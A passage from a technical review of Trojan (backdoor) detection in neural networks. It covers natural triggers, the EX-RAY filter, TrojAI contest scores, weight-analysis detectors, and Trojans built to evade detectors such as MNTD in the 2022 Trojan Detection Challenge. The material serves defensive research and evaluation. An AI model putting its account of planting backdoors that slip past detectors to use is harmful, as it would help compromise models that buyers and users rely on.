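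The patches that DeBackdoor recovered also suggest that triggers tolerate variation. On three of the four competition datasets, their textures barely resembled the originals, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The recovered patches were still usually more effective than the attacker's own triggers.

But an approximate family makes it harder to decide whether a single model is Trojaned. In four of the six LIRA experiments, the Trojaned models' average score was below 95 per cent, and in one it was 59 per cent. The standard cut-off would have missed many of them, despite the perfect AUC. Clean models averaged at most 16 per cent in the same search, so a lower cut-off would have worked. But clean models averaged up to 48 per cent in the WaNet search, so each family needs its own cut-off. Setting one would require clean models for comparison, which Popovic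 and colleagues assume the defender doesn't have.

The DeBackdoor paper compares its method to antivirus software, which looks for known kinds of threat and may miss a new one until someone adds it to the list. Some new attacks are similar enough to a known family to be detected. For instance, the patch search detected c-BaN, in which a network generates patches with varying patterns and positions. All of these tests used images. To use the method on text or speech, a defender would need new search families and new ways of making small changes to a candidate trigger.

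## Triggers in models nobody tampered with

A search can find a working trigger in a model that has no Trojan. ABS recovered patterns resembling deer antlers from clean models, and TAD raised more false alarms as it tried more colours. Such a pattern is a natural trigger, a fixed change to the input that makes an untampered model give many inputs the same wrong label. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also requires that a person still recognise the original class, so redrawing an 8 as a 7 does not count.

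Tao and colleagues searched 56 clean models from the internet, most of them image classifiers, and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. One trigger, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the image, made a standard photograph classifier assign 93.8 per cent of 50,000 test images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews.

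### Why clean models have them

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates the classes in its training data. If a small feature nearly always accompanies one class, the model may give it so much weight that adding it to an input from another class changes the predicted label.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example from a model that searches program code. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second. Each trigger they examined contained at least one word that the training data linked unusually strongly to the target. Removing that word weakened the trigger far more than removing any other. But the linked words had little effect on their own, so this bias only partly explains the triggers.

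Tao and colleagues also point to the training data as a cause. They built triggers on three image models and tried them on other models with different architectures but the same training images. Most of the triggers worked more than 70 per cent of the time.

Some classes are also naturally close together. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues measured how large a trigger a search needs for each pair of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 model. The search needed 24 pixels to turn cats into dogs and 92 to turn horses into ships. In a Trojaned model, it needed 21 pixels for the planted trigger, which turned cars into aeroplanes. A test based on size could hardly distinguish the planted trigger from the cat-to-dog trigger in the clean model.

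### Natural triggers, planted triggers and adversarial examples

A natural trigger works on many images, whereas an ordinary adversarial example is a change computed for one image and need not work on any other. A universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that makes a model misclassify most images, is more similar to a natural trigger. Tao and colleagues distinguish the two because the perturbation has no particular target class and must be too faint to notice. Chen and colleagues add that a natural trigger comes from features of the training data. That is hard to check because both teams found their triggers by optimisation, which can mix learned features with meaningless noise.

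A planted trigger differs from a natural one in that somebody trained the model to respond to it, which usually makes it stronger. In Chen and colleagues' tests on finding defects in code, planted triggers worked nearly every time, while natural ones worked on average 68 per cent of the time on one model, 38 per cent on another and 6 per cent on a third. On summarising code, natural triggers averaged only 5 and 7 per cent on two larger models, but smaller models had similarly low rates.

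In image models, though, a trigger's strength is a poor guide to tampering. Tao and colleagues studied 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, and the best natural patches they found succeeded 88 per cent of the time on average. Image warping averaged only 32 per cent, so a reliable warping trigger is better evidence of tampering than a reliable patch.

### What finding a trigger proves

Liu and colleagues ran ABS on models from the second TrojAI round, with a generous limit on trigger size. ABS found a trigger in 254 of the 276 models with polygon Trojans, or 92 per cent, but also in 218 of the 552 clean models, or 39 per cent. It was only 2.3 times as likely to find a trigger in a Trojaned model as in a clean one.

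If half of all models have Trojans, a model in which ABS finds a trigger has a 70 per cent chance of being Trojaned. If one model in a hundred has a Trojan, the chance is about 2 per cent. A stricter limit on trigger size reduces false alarms but misses Trojans with larger triggers.

### How EX-RAY filters out natural triggers

EX-RAY (Liu et al., 2022) examines triggers that another detector has found. It is based on the idea that a natural trigger works through the same features that distinguish the two classes, while a planted trigger works through features that belong to neither class.

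To identify those features, EX-RAY splits the classifier much as FeatureRE does, into a part *g* that outputs features and a part *h* that outputs a class. Suppose that *v* is an image of the source class V and *w* an image of the target class T. EX-RAY looks for a mask *M*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, such that

*h*(*M*·*g*(*w*) + (1 − *M*)·*g*(*v*)) = T and

*h*(*M*·*g*(*v*) + (1 − *M*)·*g*(*w*)) = V.

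Swapping the marked features between the two images also swaps their labels. An optimiser uses several pairs of images, starting with every feature marked and making the mask as small as it can while the labels still swap.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. A trigger search, such as ABS, supplies a trigger that turns images of V into T.
2. EX-RAY computes one mask from clean images of V and clean images of T. This mask marks the natural differences between the classes.
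3. It computes a second mask from clean images of V and the same images with the trigger added. This mask marks the features through which the trigger works.
4. It discards the trigger as natural if the overlap between the masks is more than 80 per cent of the smaller mask. It also discards the trigger if each mask can do the other's job, swapping the labels with more than 80 per cent accuracy.
5. It flags the model if any trigger remains.

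The table shows the overlap test on five features, with invented values. The overlap is the sum, over all features, of the smaller of the two mask values.

| Feature | V compared with T | Natural trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Size of mask | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Overlap with V–T mask | – | 1.5 | 0.1 |
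| Overlap needed to discard | – | 1.2 | 1.44 |

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also change a label by suppressing features of the source class. If EX-RAY only copied target features into source images, it could miss features that such a trigger shares with the natural difference between the classes. In one clean TrojAI model, the two masks shared a single feature when Liu and colleagues tested one direction, but had much in common when they tested both.

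### What EX-RAY gains and loses

In each cell, the first figure is for ABS alone and the second for ABS with EX-RAY.

| Models and trigger | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0 → 88.3 |
| Round 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6 → 87.4 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2 → 87.0 |
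| Round 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 52.8 → 81.2 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2 → 85.9 |
| Round 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53.1 → 80.9 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 70.8 → 100 |

EX-RAY removed 78 to 100 per cent of the false alarms, and Liu and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points. EX-RAY also discarded up to 30 per cent of ABS's correct detections, which they describe as an increase in missed detections of up to 30 per cent. The number of missed Trojans rose more steeply than that. For polygons, it went from 22 to 78 in round 2 and from 6 to 38 in round 4.

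The gain in accuracy also depends on the detector that EX-RAY is added to. Liu and colleagues set ABS to accept large triggers so that it would miss few Trojans, which produced many false alarms for EX-RAY to remove. On the polygon models of round 4, a detector that labelled every model clean would have been right 78 per cent of the time, far more often than ABS alone. When Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to a more selective detector from SRI, accuracy rose only from 85.8 to 88.2 per cent.

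On the contest's hidden test models, ABS with EX-RAY had an AUC of about 0.90 in all three rounds, compared with 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 for ABS alone. EX-RAY also makes a recovered trigger much better evidence of a Trojan. Among the polygon models of round 2, a Trojaned model was 21 times as likely as a clean one to produce a trigger that passed EX-RAY's filter. If one model in a hundred has a Trojan, a model flagged with EX-RAY has a 17 per cent chance of being Trojaned, compared with 2 per cent without it.

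The filter is less reliable when an attacker builds the trigger from the target class's own features. Liu and colleagues planted Trojans with the target class "dog", using a piece of a dog photograph as the trigger. When the piece covered about a fifth of the image, EX-RAY detected only five of ten Trojaned models. But the same piece already made clean models output "dog" 70 per cent of the time, so planting the Trojan gained the attacker little.

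### Natural Trojans in the TrojAI image tests

Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in the first twelve TrojAI rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had misclassified. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean test models, or 7 per cent, with the share ranging from 1 to 14 per cent in individual rounds.

The misjudged models tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. This is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. It seems to have partly worked, since ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2 at the same size limit. Perhaps adversarial training removes some natural triggers but makes clean and Trojaned models harder to distinguish in other ways. Reese and colleagues did not establish a cause, and detectors correctly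 judged many models with similar training.

To test whether clean models really have triggers, researchers optimised patches of various sizes against the traffic-sign models of round 11, placing them either on the sign or in the background. Large patches often worked on clean and Trojaned models alike. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted polygons, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time only on some Trojaned models. In many of these cases, the optimisation had found the planted Trojan. Where the source class had a planted trigger, 73 per cent of the successful patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

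Reese and colleagues then excluded every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and Trojaned models. None of the small patches on the sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time. Black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs all did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign does not explain the results.

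A cut-off of 80 per cent would therefore have separated planted from natural triggers here, but not in the photograph classifier that Tao and colleagues fooled with a much smaller patch. TrojAI's adversarial training may partly explain the difference. Round 11 was also an odd choice for studying false alarms, because at least half the teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models.

Natural Trojans need not involve a patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that labels aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it. They did not test this example, but they trained a model on more than a million satellite images and checked whether its errors varied with the time of day, the month, cloud cover or location. Its error rate on military facilities between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at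 other times by 14.3 standard errors. That rules out chance, but this score grows with both the number of images and the difference in error rates, so it does not show how useful the weakness would be to an attacker.

### Language models

Reese and colleagues define a natural Trojan in a language model as harmful behaviour that the model learned from patterns in ordinary training data. Their experiments, however, used planted triggers. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it processes a later one. In versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, a trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in a clean model or one with a different trigger. They used only five prompts for each of two trigger words and left natural Trojans to future work, so their results can't be used to estimate how often large language models have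 natural triggers.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries of code, searched the small model for triggers, and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One worked 12 per cent of the time and the other two failed.

### Should a natural trigger count as an error?

Reese and colleagues count a flagged clean model as an error, even if it has a natural trigger. They argue that planted triggers are so much more reliable that they amount to a different kind of attack. Flagging models for natural triggers would also be impractical. Tao and colleagues found one in every model they searched, so a detector that flagged all such models would give a buyer no way to choose between vendors and would cast suspicion on honest ones.

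The distinction between clean and Trojaned models also matters for repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five models of each kind to ignore the triggers they had found. The average trigger needed to fool the Trojaned models grew from 19 to 97 pixels, but only from 26 to 60 for the clean models. The clean models also lost more accuracy.

Tao and colleagues take the opposite view. They compare natural triggers to software bugs, which an intruder can exploit as easily as a deliberate backdoor. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find these triggers with the same search a defender uses, without touching the training data. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not anyone planted the trigger during training.

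Both positions are reasonable, depending on whether a buyer is concerned about the vendor's honesty or the model's safety. A buyer needs a filter like EX-RAY to check for tampering, but for safety should be wary of any trigger that works reliably on new images, even if EX-RAY would discard it. Detection benchmarks score detectors only on whether they identify tampering, so the false alarms they count can include clean models that an attacker could exploit.

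## Detection rates on ordinary Trojans

Many of the detection rates so far come from models that a detector's own developers trained, or from tests by the developers of a rival detector. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, by contrast, NIST and partner laboratories trained the models, and research teams under contract wrote detectors without seeing the models used to score them. The programme's results are probably the best evidence on detecting Trojans that nobody designed to evade a particular detector.

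### How the contests worked

The test teams trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with Trojans. The smallest had a few small layers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. For most rounds, the organisers published a labelled training set and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. A team could submit its detector about twice a day as a self-contained software package, and NIST ran it on the test set on a machine without internet access. The holdout set showed whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

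Reese and colleagues explain that if the teams had run the tests themselves, they could have examined each model's inputs and outputs by hand. The programme called for automatic detectors and excluded human inspection, so its scores don't measure what a person could learn by studying a model's outputs.

The organisers supplied 1,000 labelled training models for the first image round and 12 for a 2024 round on language models. They cut the number deliberately because a real defender may have few examples. To meet the target in one of the early rounds, a detector needed a cross-entropy loss below 0.345, about half the loss of a detector that assigns every model a 0.5 probability of containing a Trojan.

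The organisers tried to make the rounds hard, though they did not train Trojans against a particular team's detector. Before the round on Android apps, they tested some existing detection methods on their models. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 on one kind of attack. The contestants later reached an AUC of 0.99.

### Trigger inversion in 17 rounds

Reese and colleagues list 30 trigger inversion scores from teams led by Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and SRI. Each cell gives the AUC, then the loss.

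| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 6.19 | 0.88 / 0.47 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 1.54 | 0.91 / 0.37 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 1.35 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | – |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | – |
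| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | – |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | – |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 / 0.28 | – | – |
| Game agents, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 / 0.11 |
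| Game agents, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 / 0.06 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 / 0.29 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 / 0.32 | – | 1.00 / 0.28 |

Purdue's detectors scored an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds where they appear, on tasks as different as recognising signs and answering questions. Indiana's scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on images, with losses worse than constant guessing. These gaps are much larger than one would expect from luck, since with 144 test models an AUC of 0.90 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. The success of a trigger search evidently depends a lot on how a team carries it out.

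The best AUC was below 0.90 in only two rounds, the images of September 2022 and the network traffic of February 2024. But the table makes trigger inversion look somewhat better than it was. It covers 17 of the 25 sets of models built for detection, and Reese and colleagues introduce it as a record of where the method succeeded. The March 2021 scores deserve little weight because some models labelled clean had Trojans. SRI's detector for game agents does not recover triggers, and SRI's score on large language models matches that of a method that looks for memorised text.

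The choice of measure could also change which entry looked best. In the December 2022 round, on models that detect malicious PDF files, one team submitted a detector that scored every model either 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest loss of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team used a wider range of scores and had the highest AUC, 0.992, but a loss of 0.244. A detector would get exactly the first entry's loss and AUC if it flagged all 60 Trojaned models and 5 of the 60 clean ones. About 92 per cent of the flagged models would then have Trojans, so 0.92 would be the best score to give them. The second entry's higher AUC means that it was better at ranking Trojaned models above clean ones.

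### Weight analysis

Some of the strongest entries neither stimulated outputs nor looked for triggers, but relied on weight analysis alone.

A method from UC San Diego examines the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger is universal, features from every kind of image have to count toward the target class, so that class's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The method adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes.

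Other detectors learn the signs of a Trojan from labelled models. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat each weight as a feature. They first choose the 25 arrays of weights that best separate clean from Trojaned training models. Within these, they keep the 1,000 individual weights that are most informative on their own. If *x* is the list of those 1,000 values in a suspect model, the probability of a Trojan is

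*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))),

where training sets the coefficients *w* and the constant *b*. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the defender needs a separate classifier for each architecture.

The method works best when all the models began as copies of one public model. Huster and colleagues then subtract the public model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed. Models that start from random weights are harder to compare, because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. The fortieth weight in one may correspond to the ninetieth in another. Sorting the weights in each array by size removes this problem but discards their positions. On CIFAR-10 models trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00. On one architecture from TrojAI's round 11, whose models had a common starting point, it lowered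 the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

It is less clear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues could do no better than guessing when they used the average size of the weights to tell clean and Trojaned models from round 11 apart. Trojaned models might be expected to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each array separately was right 64 per cent of the time. Huster and colleagues acknowledge having no strong explanation for why such features help.

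The next table compares trigger inversion with the linear classifier and with a detector from the research institute ICSI, which learns from summary statistics of the weights. The table leaves out SRI's scores on game agents for the reason given above.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| 11, images | 0.86 / 0.48 | – | 0.99 / 0.10 |
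| 13, object detection | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 1.14 |
| 14, game agents | – | 0.99 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.08 |
| 15, answering questions | – | 0.95 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.25 |
| 16, game agents | – | 0.95 / 0.23 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| 17, Android apps | 0.99 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.11 | – |
| 18, network traffic | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.97 | – |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew larger, but its results were mixed. Where this table allows a comparison, trigger inversion was clearly ahead in round 13, clearly behind in round 11 and about level in the other three. It was also ahead in round 9, which had three text tasks and where Purdue scored 0.92. Each linear classifier had only about 23 training models in that round, and they often did poorly. Even after Huster and colleagues added the released test models to the training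 data, the average AUC was 0.77. Weight analysis takes much less computing time, though. ICSI's detector checked all the Android models in 12 minutes, or about six seconds each.

Round 13 provides the best argument for searching. Its test models had different triggers from its training models, and according to Huster and colleagues only one technique, a form of trigger inversion, had an AUC above 0.8. A classifier trained on weights learns what earlier Trojans did to a model, which may not help with new ones, whereas a trigger search looks for the misbehaviour itself. However, weight analysis can still work on new triggers. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained their detector on Trojans with one trigger and tested it on another. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

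The way TrojAI's models were built may also have favoured weight analysis. Reese and colleagues write that the builders trained models from random weights whenever possible, because a shared starting point makes Trojans much easier to detect. But according to Huster and colleagues and another chapter of the programme's report, the models in most rounds did share a starting point. The linear classifier also generally needs about 50 labelled models. Someone who has bought a single traffic-sign network has no labelled models, but could in principle run a trigger search on that network alone.

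### The place of output stimulation

Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main strategies that emerged from the programme. That does not show that output stimulation performed worse, because teams can abandon an approach that is awkward to apply, and the programme's report has no table of scores for output stimulation like the one for trigger inversion.

Some entries came close to output stimulation, including SRI's test for game agents, which measures the sensitivity of an agent's choices and its estimates of future reward. In a game where the agent has to avoid lava, seeing lava makes a normal agent much less likely to choose some moves, but it doesn't deter a Trojaned agent from walking into the lava. A classifier trained on labelled agents turns these measurements into a score. The detector needs gradients, so it is not a black-box method, but it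 judges agents by how they respond to clean inputs. Its AUC was 0.99 in the first game round and, without retuning, 0.98 in the second. Under the definitions used here, these two rounds support output stimulation more than trigger search.

In round 13, SRI also tried a detector that records which objects a model confuses with which others. Its AUC was 0.76, about the same as ICSI's weight statistics and well below Purdue's 0.93. The detector is a mixed case because it uses images to which SRI had added candidate triggers.

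MNTD is a purer example of output stimulation. The paper on EX-RAY, the filter for natural triggers, reports that contestants tried MNTD in the early image rounds and that it did worse than ABS combined with EX-RAY, but gives no scores for MNTD.

Those rounds were poorly suited to MNTD. The round 2 models used 22 architectures, and each model recognised its own set of signs, which varied in number. MNTD's classifier reads a fixed list of class scores, so it cannot compare such models without some adaptation. However, TrojAI supplied about a thousand labelled models, so a team would not have needed to train shadow models. A poor result here would show that MNTD does not transfer easily between tasks, which is a weakness for a marketplace with many kinds of model. Outputs could still be informative when the task is fixed.

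The EX-RAY paper also tests several detectors on the same CIFAR-10 models, which all have the same ten classes. Twenty models are clean, and 20 have each of two unusual Trojans. A composite trigger combines ordinary features of different classes, for example by placing two familiar objects in one image. A reflection trigger is a faint second image, like a reflection in a window.

| Detector | Composite: Trojaned / clean flagged | Accuracy | Reflection: Trojaned / clean flagged | Accuracy |
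|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 15 / 6 | 73% | 11 / 8 | 58% |
| Neural Cleanse | 7 / 3 | 60% | 5 / 5 | 50% |
| DeepInspect | 20 / 19 | 53% | 20 / 20 | 50% |
| TABOR | 3 / 0 | 58% | 2 / 0 | 55% |
| K-Arm | 3 / 1 | 55% | 18 / 15 | 58% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 17 / 3 | 85% | 18 / 4 | 85% |

On composite Trojans, MNTD, the only output-stimulation method, did better than four of the five trigger searches and worse than the fifth. So few models were tested that its lead over the four is uncertain. On reflection Trojans, MNTD's 23 correct verdicts out of 40 could easily be luck, and so could the results of the same four searches. DeepInspect and TABOR did poorly even though the developers gave each the cut-off that suited it best.

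EX-RAY's developers had an obvious interest in a good result in the last row, but adding their filter to other searches also helped. On composite Trojans, it raised the accuracy of both Neural Cleanse and K-Arm to 75 per cent, about level with MNTD. These results suggest that a search needs a good way of rejecting false triggers before it clearly beats stimulation, so they don't support a general claim that searching is better.

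### From one round to the next

Reese and colleagues tested each detector that teams had submitted to image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. A high score in one round often did not carry over to another, although the signs and triggers were similar throughout.

The team from UC San Diego and the chip designer ARM did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Its members, who included Zhang and Koushanfar, presumably submitted TAD, their search with coloured squares, or a close variant. Some failure on round 4 is unsurprising, because its triggers worked only under certain conditions. The failure on round 2 is more informative, because that round used the same kinds of trigger as round 3. Round 2's clean models had no adversarial training and many natural triggers, so the squares may have caused too many false positives. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that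 the settings that worked so well in round 3 were specific to that round.

Purdue's detectors became more general over time. Its round 2 and round 3 detectors did poorly on round 4, but some of its round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3. SRI's round 4 detectors did well only on round 4.

A detector can also overfit within a round by learning peculiarities of the training models. Three of Purdue's early submissions to round 4 did very well on the training set but badly on both hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the training set but much better on the hidden sets, and beat the round. Reese and colleagues found no sign that the teams whose results they plotted did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions probably did not inflate these teams' scores by much.

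### Which models detectors misjudge

A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still perform much better on some kinds of model than on others. Reese and colleagues took the better detectors in each round, usually those with an AUC above 0.85 and a loss below 0.5, and checked which models these detectors classified correctly at a cut-off score of 0.5.

| Round | Models compared | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
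| Three text tasks, January 2022 | one kind of phrase trigger, in models that find names | 32% |
| | all other models | 86% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | fewer than four passes through the training data | 94% |
| | four or more | 75% |
| Images, September 2022 | fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| | more than 15 classes | 87% |

In the first result, detectors with an average AUC of 0.88 missed about two-thirds of the Trojans with this phrase trigger, but the result comes from only about 17 models, each judged by up to 25 detectors that often made the same mistakes. The figures also cannot show what caused the errors. In round 4, for example, the organisers tested about 300 of the roughly 900 million different models the settings allowed, so a setting that seems to matter may only have occurred together with one that does.

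Architecture often made little difference, but in the September 2022 image round, Indiana's detectors correctly classified 95 per cent of ResNet-50 models and only 67 per cent of MobileNet models. Filters were easier to detect than patches in that round, and accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on Trojaned models without a filter trigger. This is the opposite of what Neural Cleanse's difficulties with filters would suggest, probably because the teams had put so much work into filters by then.

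Different teams also made different mistakes. When researchers at Johns Hopkins University combined each team's best entry in rounds 0 to 10, the combination had a lower loss than the best single entry in ten of the eleven rounds. In the round on finding names in text, it reduced the loss from 0.297 to 0.164. Part of this gain may come from better-chosen probabilities, because the combination learned from labelled models in the same test set, though never from the ones it was classifying.

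A Trojan with a low attack success rate should also be harder to find, because a search that accepts only triggers that work on nearly every image will reject one that works on half of them. The closest evidence comes from comparing Trojaned models by how accurately they give the attacker's chosen answers on inputs with the trigger. In the January 2022 text round, detectors correctly classified 90 per cent of the models that did this best and 72 per cent of the rest. In the August 2022 round on object detection, the figures were 88 and 75 per cent.

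The February 2023 round on object detection had the opposite pattern. Detectors correctly judged 72 per cent of the models with the more accurate Trojans and 91 per cent of the others. Models that were more accurate on clean images were also harder to judge in that round, so the pattern may reflect how well the builders trained the whole model more than the strength of the Trojan.

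## Detection rates on Trojans built to avoid detection

Unlike the Trojans in the TrojAI contests, an adaptive Trojan comes from an attacker who knows a particular detector and tries to evade it. A detection rate on adaptive Trojans is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker knew, which detector the attacker targeted, and whether the attacker or the defender made the last change.

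### Knowledge, target and the last move

An attacker may know only that the buyer will look for a trigger, may have read the published method, or may have a copy of the detector with all its settings. MNTD-robust, for example, is designed for an attacker who knows the method but not the detector's random weights.

A Trojan is adaptive only with respect to the detector its maker designed it to avoid. With any other detector, it may be harder or easier to find than an ordinary Trojan.

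The attacker has the last move when training a Trojan to evade an existing detector. The defender has it when retraining the detector on such Trojans or designing a new one after seeing them. A buyer who runs a well-known detector on a newly released model leaves the last move to the attacker, who could have trained the Trojan against that detector. Rechecking an old model with a new detector gives the buyer the last move.

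### Unequal opposition

Comparing output stimulation with trigger search is fair only if attackers worked equally hard to evade both. If an attacker hopes to evade both detectors but trains the Trojan directly against only one detector's score, a low AUC for that detector reflects the attacker's effort as well as the detector's weakness.

In tests by Sahabandu and colleagues, Trojans built to avoid detection reduced MNTD's AUC from at least 0.94 to at most 0.06, though it recovered to 0.28–0.88 when retraining MNTD was the last step. The Trojans were less directly designed to evade Neural Cleanse and TABOR, whose AUCs fell from 0.57–0.93 to 0.50–0.67.

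An AUC near 0 means the ranking is reversed, so nearly every Trojaned model scores below nearly every clean one. A defender who knew this could reverse the scores and detect almost all the Trojans, which would not work at an AUC of 0.5, where the ranking carries no information. The drop in MNTD's AUC is still dangerous, because a defender who trusts the scores will accept the Trojaned models first. But it does not show that trigger search resists attackers better, because Neural Cleanse faced a less direct attack and was already close to chance on some tasks before the attack.

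### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition with five tracks, in which some entrants hid Trojans and others looked for them. In the detection track, entrants trained detectors on labelled networks and then classified unlabelled ones. The 3,000 networks recognised digits, traffic signs or small photographs. Half had Trojans, triggered by patches or whole-image overlays, and the organisers had made all the Trojans harder to detect than standard ones. In two more tracks, all the networks had Trojans, and entrants had to identify the target class or locate the trigger.

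In the evasion track, each team submitted 200 Trojaned digit networks with attack success rates above 97 per cent and tried to get them past three detectors. For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit networks, half of them with Trojans made by one of the three best evasion methods, and asked entrants to identify the Trojaned ones.

The highest AUC among the three detectors was 0.94 on standard Trojans, 0.74 on the organisers' evasive Trojans, and between 0.49 and 0.54 on the three winning teams' Trojans.

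One of the three detectors was MNTD, which the organisers trained on the submitted networks. It did no better than chance, even though it was trained after the attackers had finished and on examples of the same Trojans it had to detect. This is stronger evidence against MNTD than a failure against attackers who could respond to the trained detector, although MNTD had fewer than 200 Trojaned examples to learn from, compared with the 2,048 that Xu and colleagues used. The other two detectors were simple and fixed. The scoring rule mistakenly rewarded teams for pushing these two below 0.5, where a defender could have done better than chance by reversing the scores.

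The table gives AUCs for three well-known detectors and for the best entry.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection track, four datasets | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Final round, digits only | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Neural Cleanse did somewhat better than MNTD in both rounds, but ABS, which also searches for triggers, did not. The comparison was also uneven, because the evasion track had tested its Trojans against MNTD but not against Neural Cleanse or ABS. The two trigger searches therefore failed against Trojans designed to evade other detectors.

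The perfect scores in the last column show that these Trojans were hidden only from existing detectors. Two of the winning teams analysed weights. Exness, which won the detection track, computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained a regression on them. A team from Indiana University Bloomington reached 1.00 in the final round with a deep classifier that took the weights as input. Mazeika and colleagues infer that it may be difficult to plant a Trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. However, like the weight classifiers in TrojAI, these detectors were trained on many labelled networks.

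Trigger search also did much better once its developers could respond to the new Trojans. The PurdueRutgers team combined two searches, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, and identified the correct target class for 96.2 per cent of networks. The figure was 55.7 per cent for Neural Cleanse, 41.6 per cent for ABS and 28.6 per cent for a modified MNTD. DeBackdoor's high AUCs, reported earlier, were measured partly on this competition's models.

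Locating the trigger was far harder. The organisers scored each prediction by dividing the area where the predicted and true patches overlapped by the total area the two covered. The best entry averaged 28.4 per cent, PurdueRutgers 28.1 per cent and Neural Cleanse 6.6 per cent. In an ordinary Trojaned model, a search might score badly because it found a different trigger that also works. Mazeika and colleagues consider this less likely here, because they had trained the networks to behave normally when shown an incorrect trigger.

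### What makes a Trojan detectable

The Indiana team's chapter in TrojAI's final report offers a theory of why some Trojans are easier to detect than others. The theory compares two distributions of input-answer pairs, one defined by the model's proper task and one learned by the Trojaned model. The distance *d* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of pairs.

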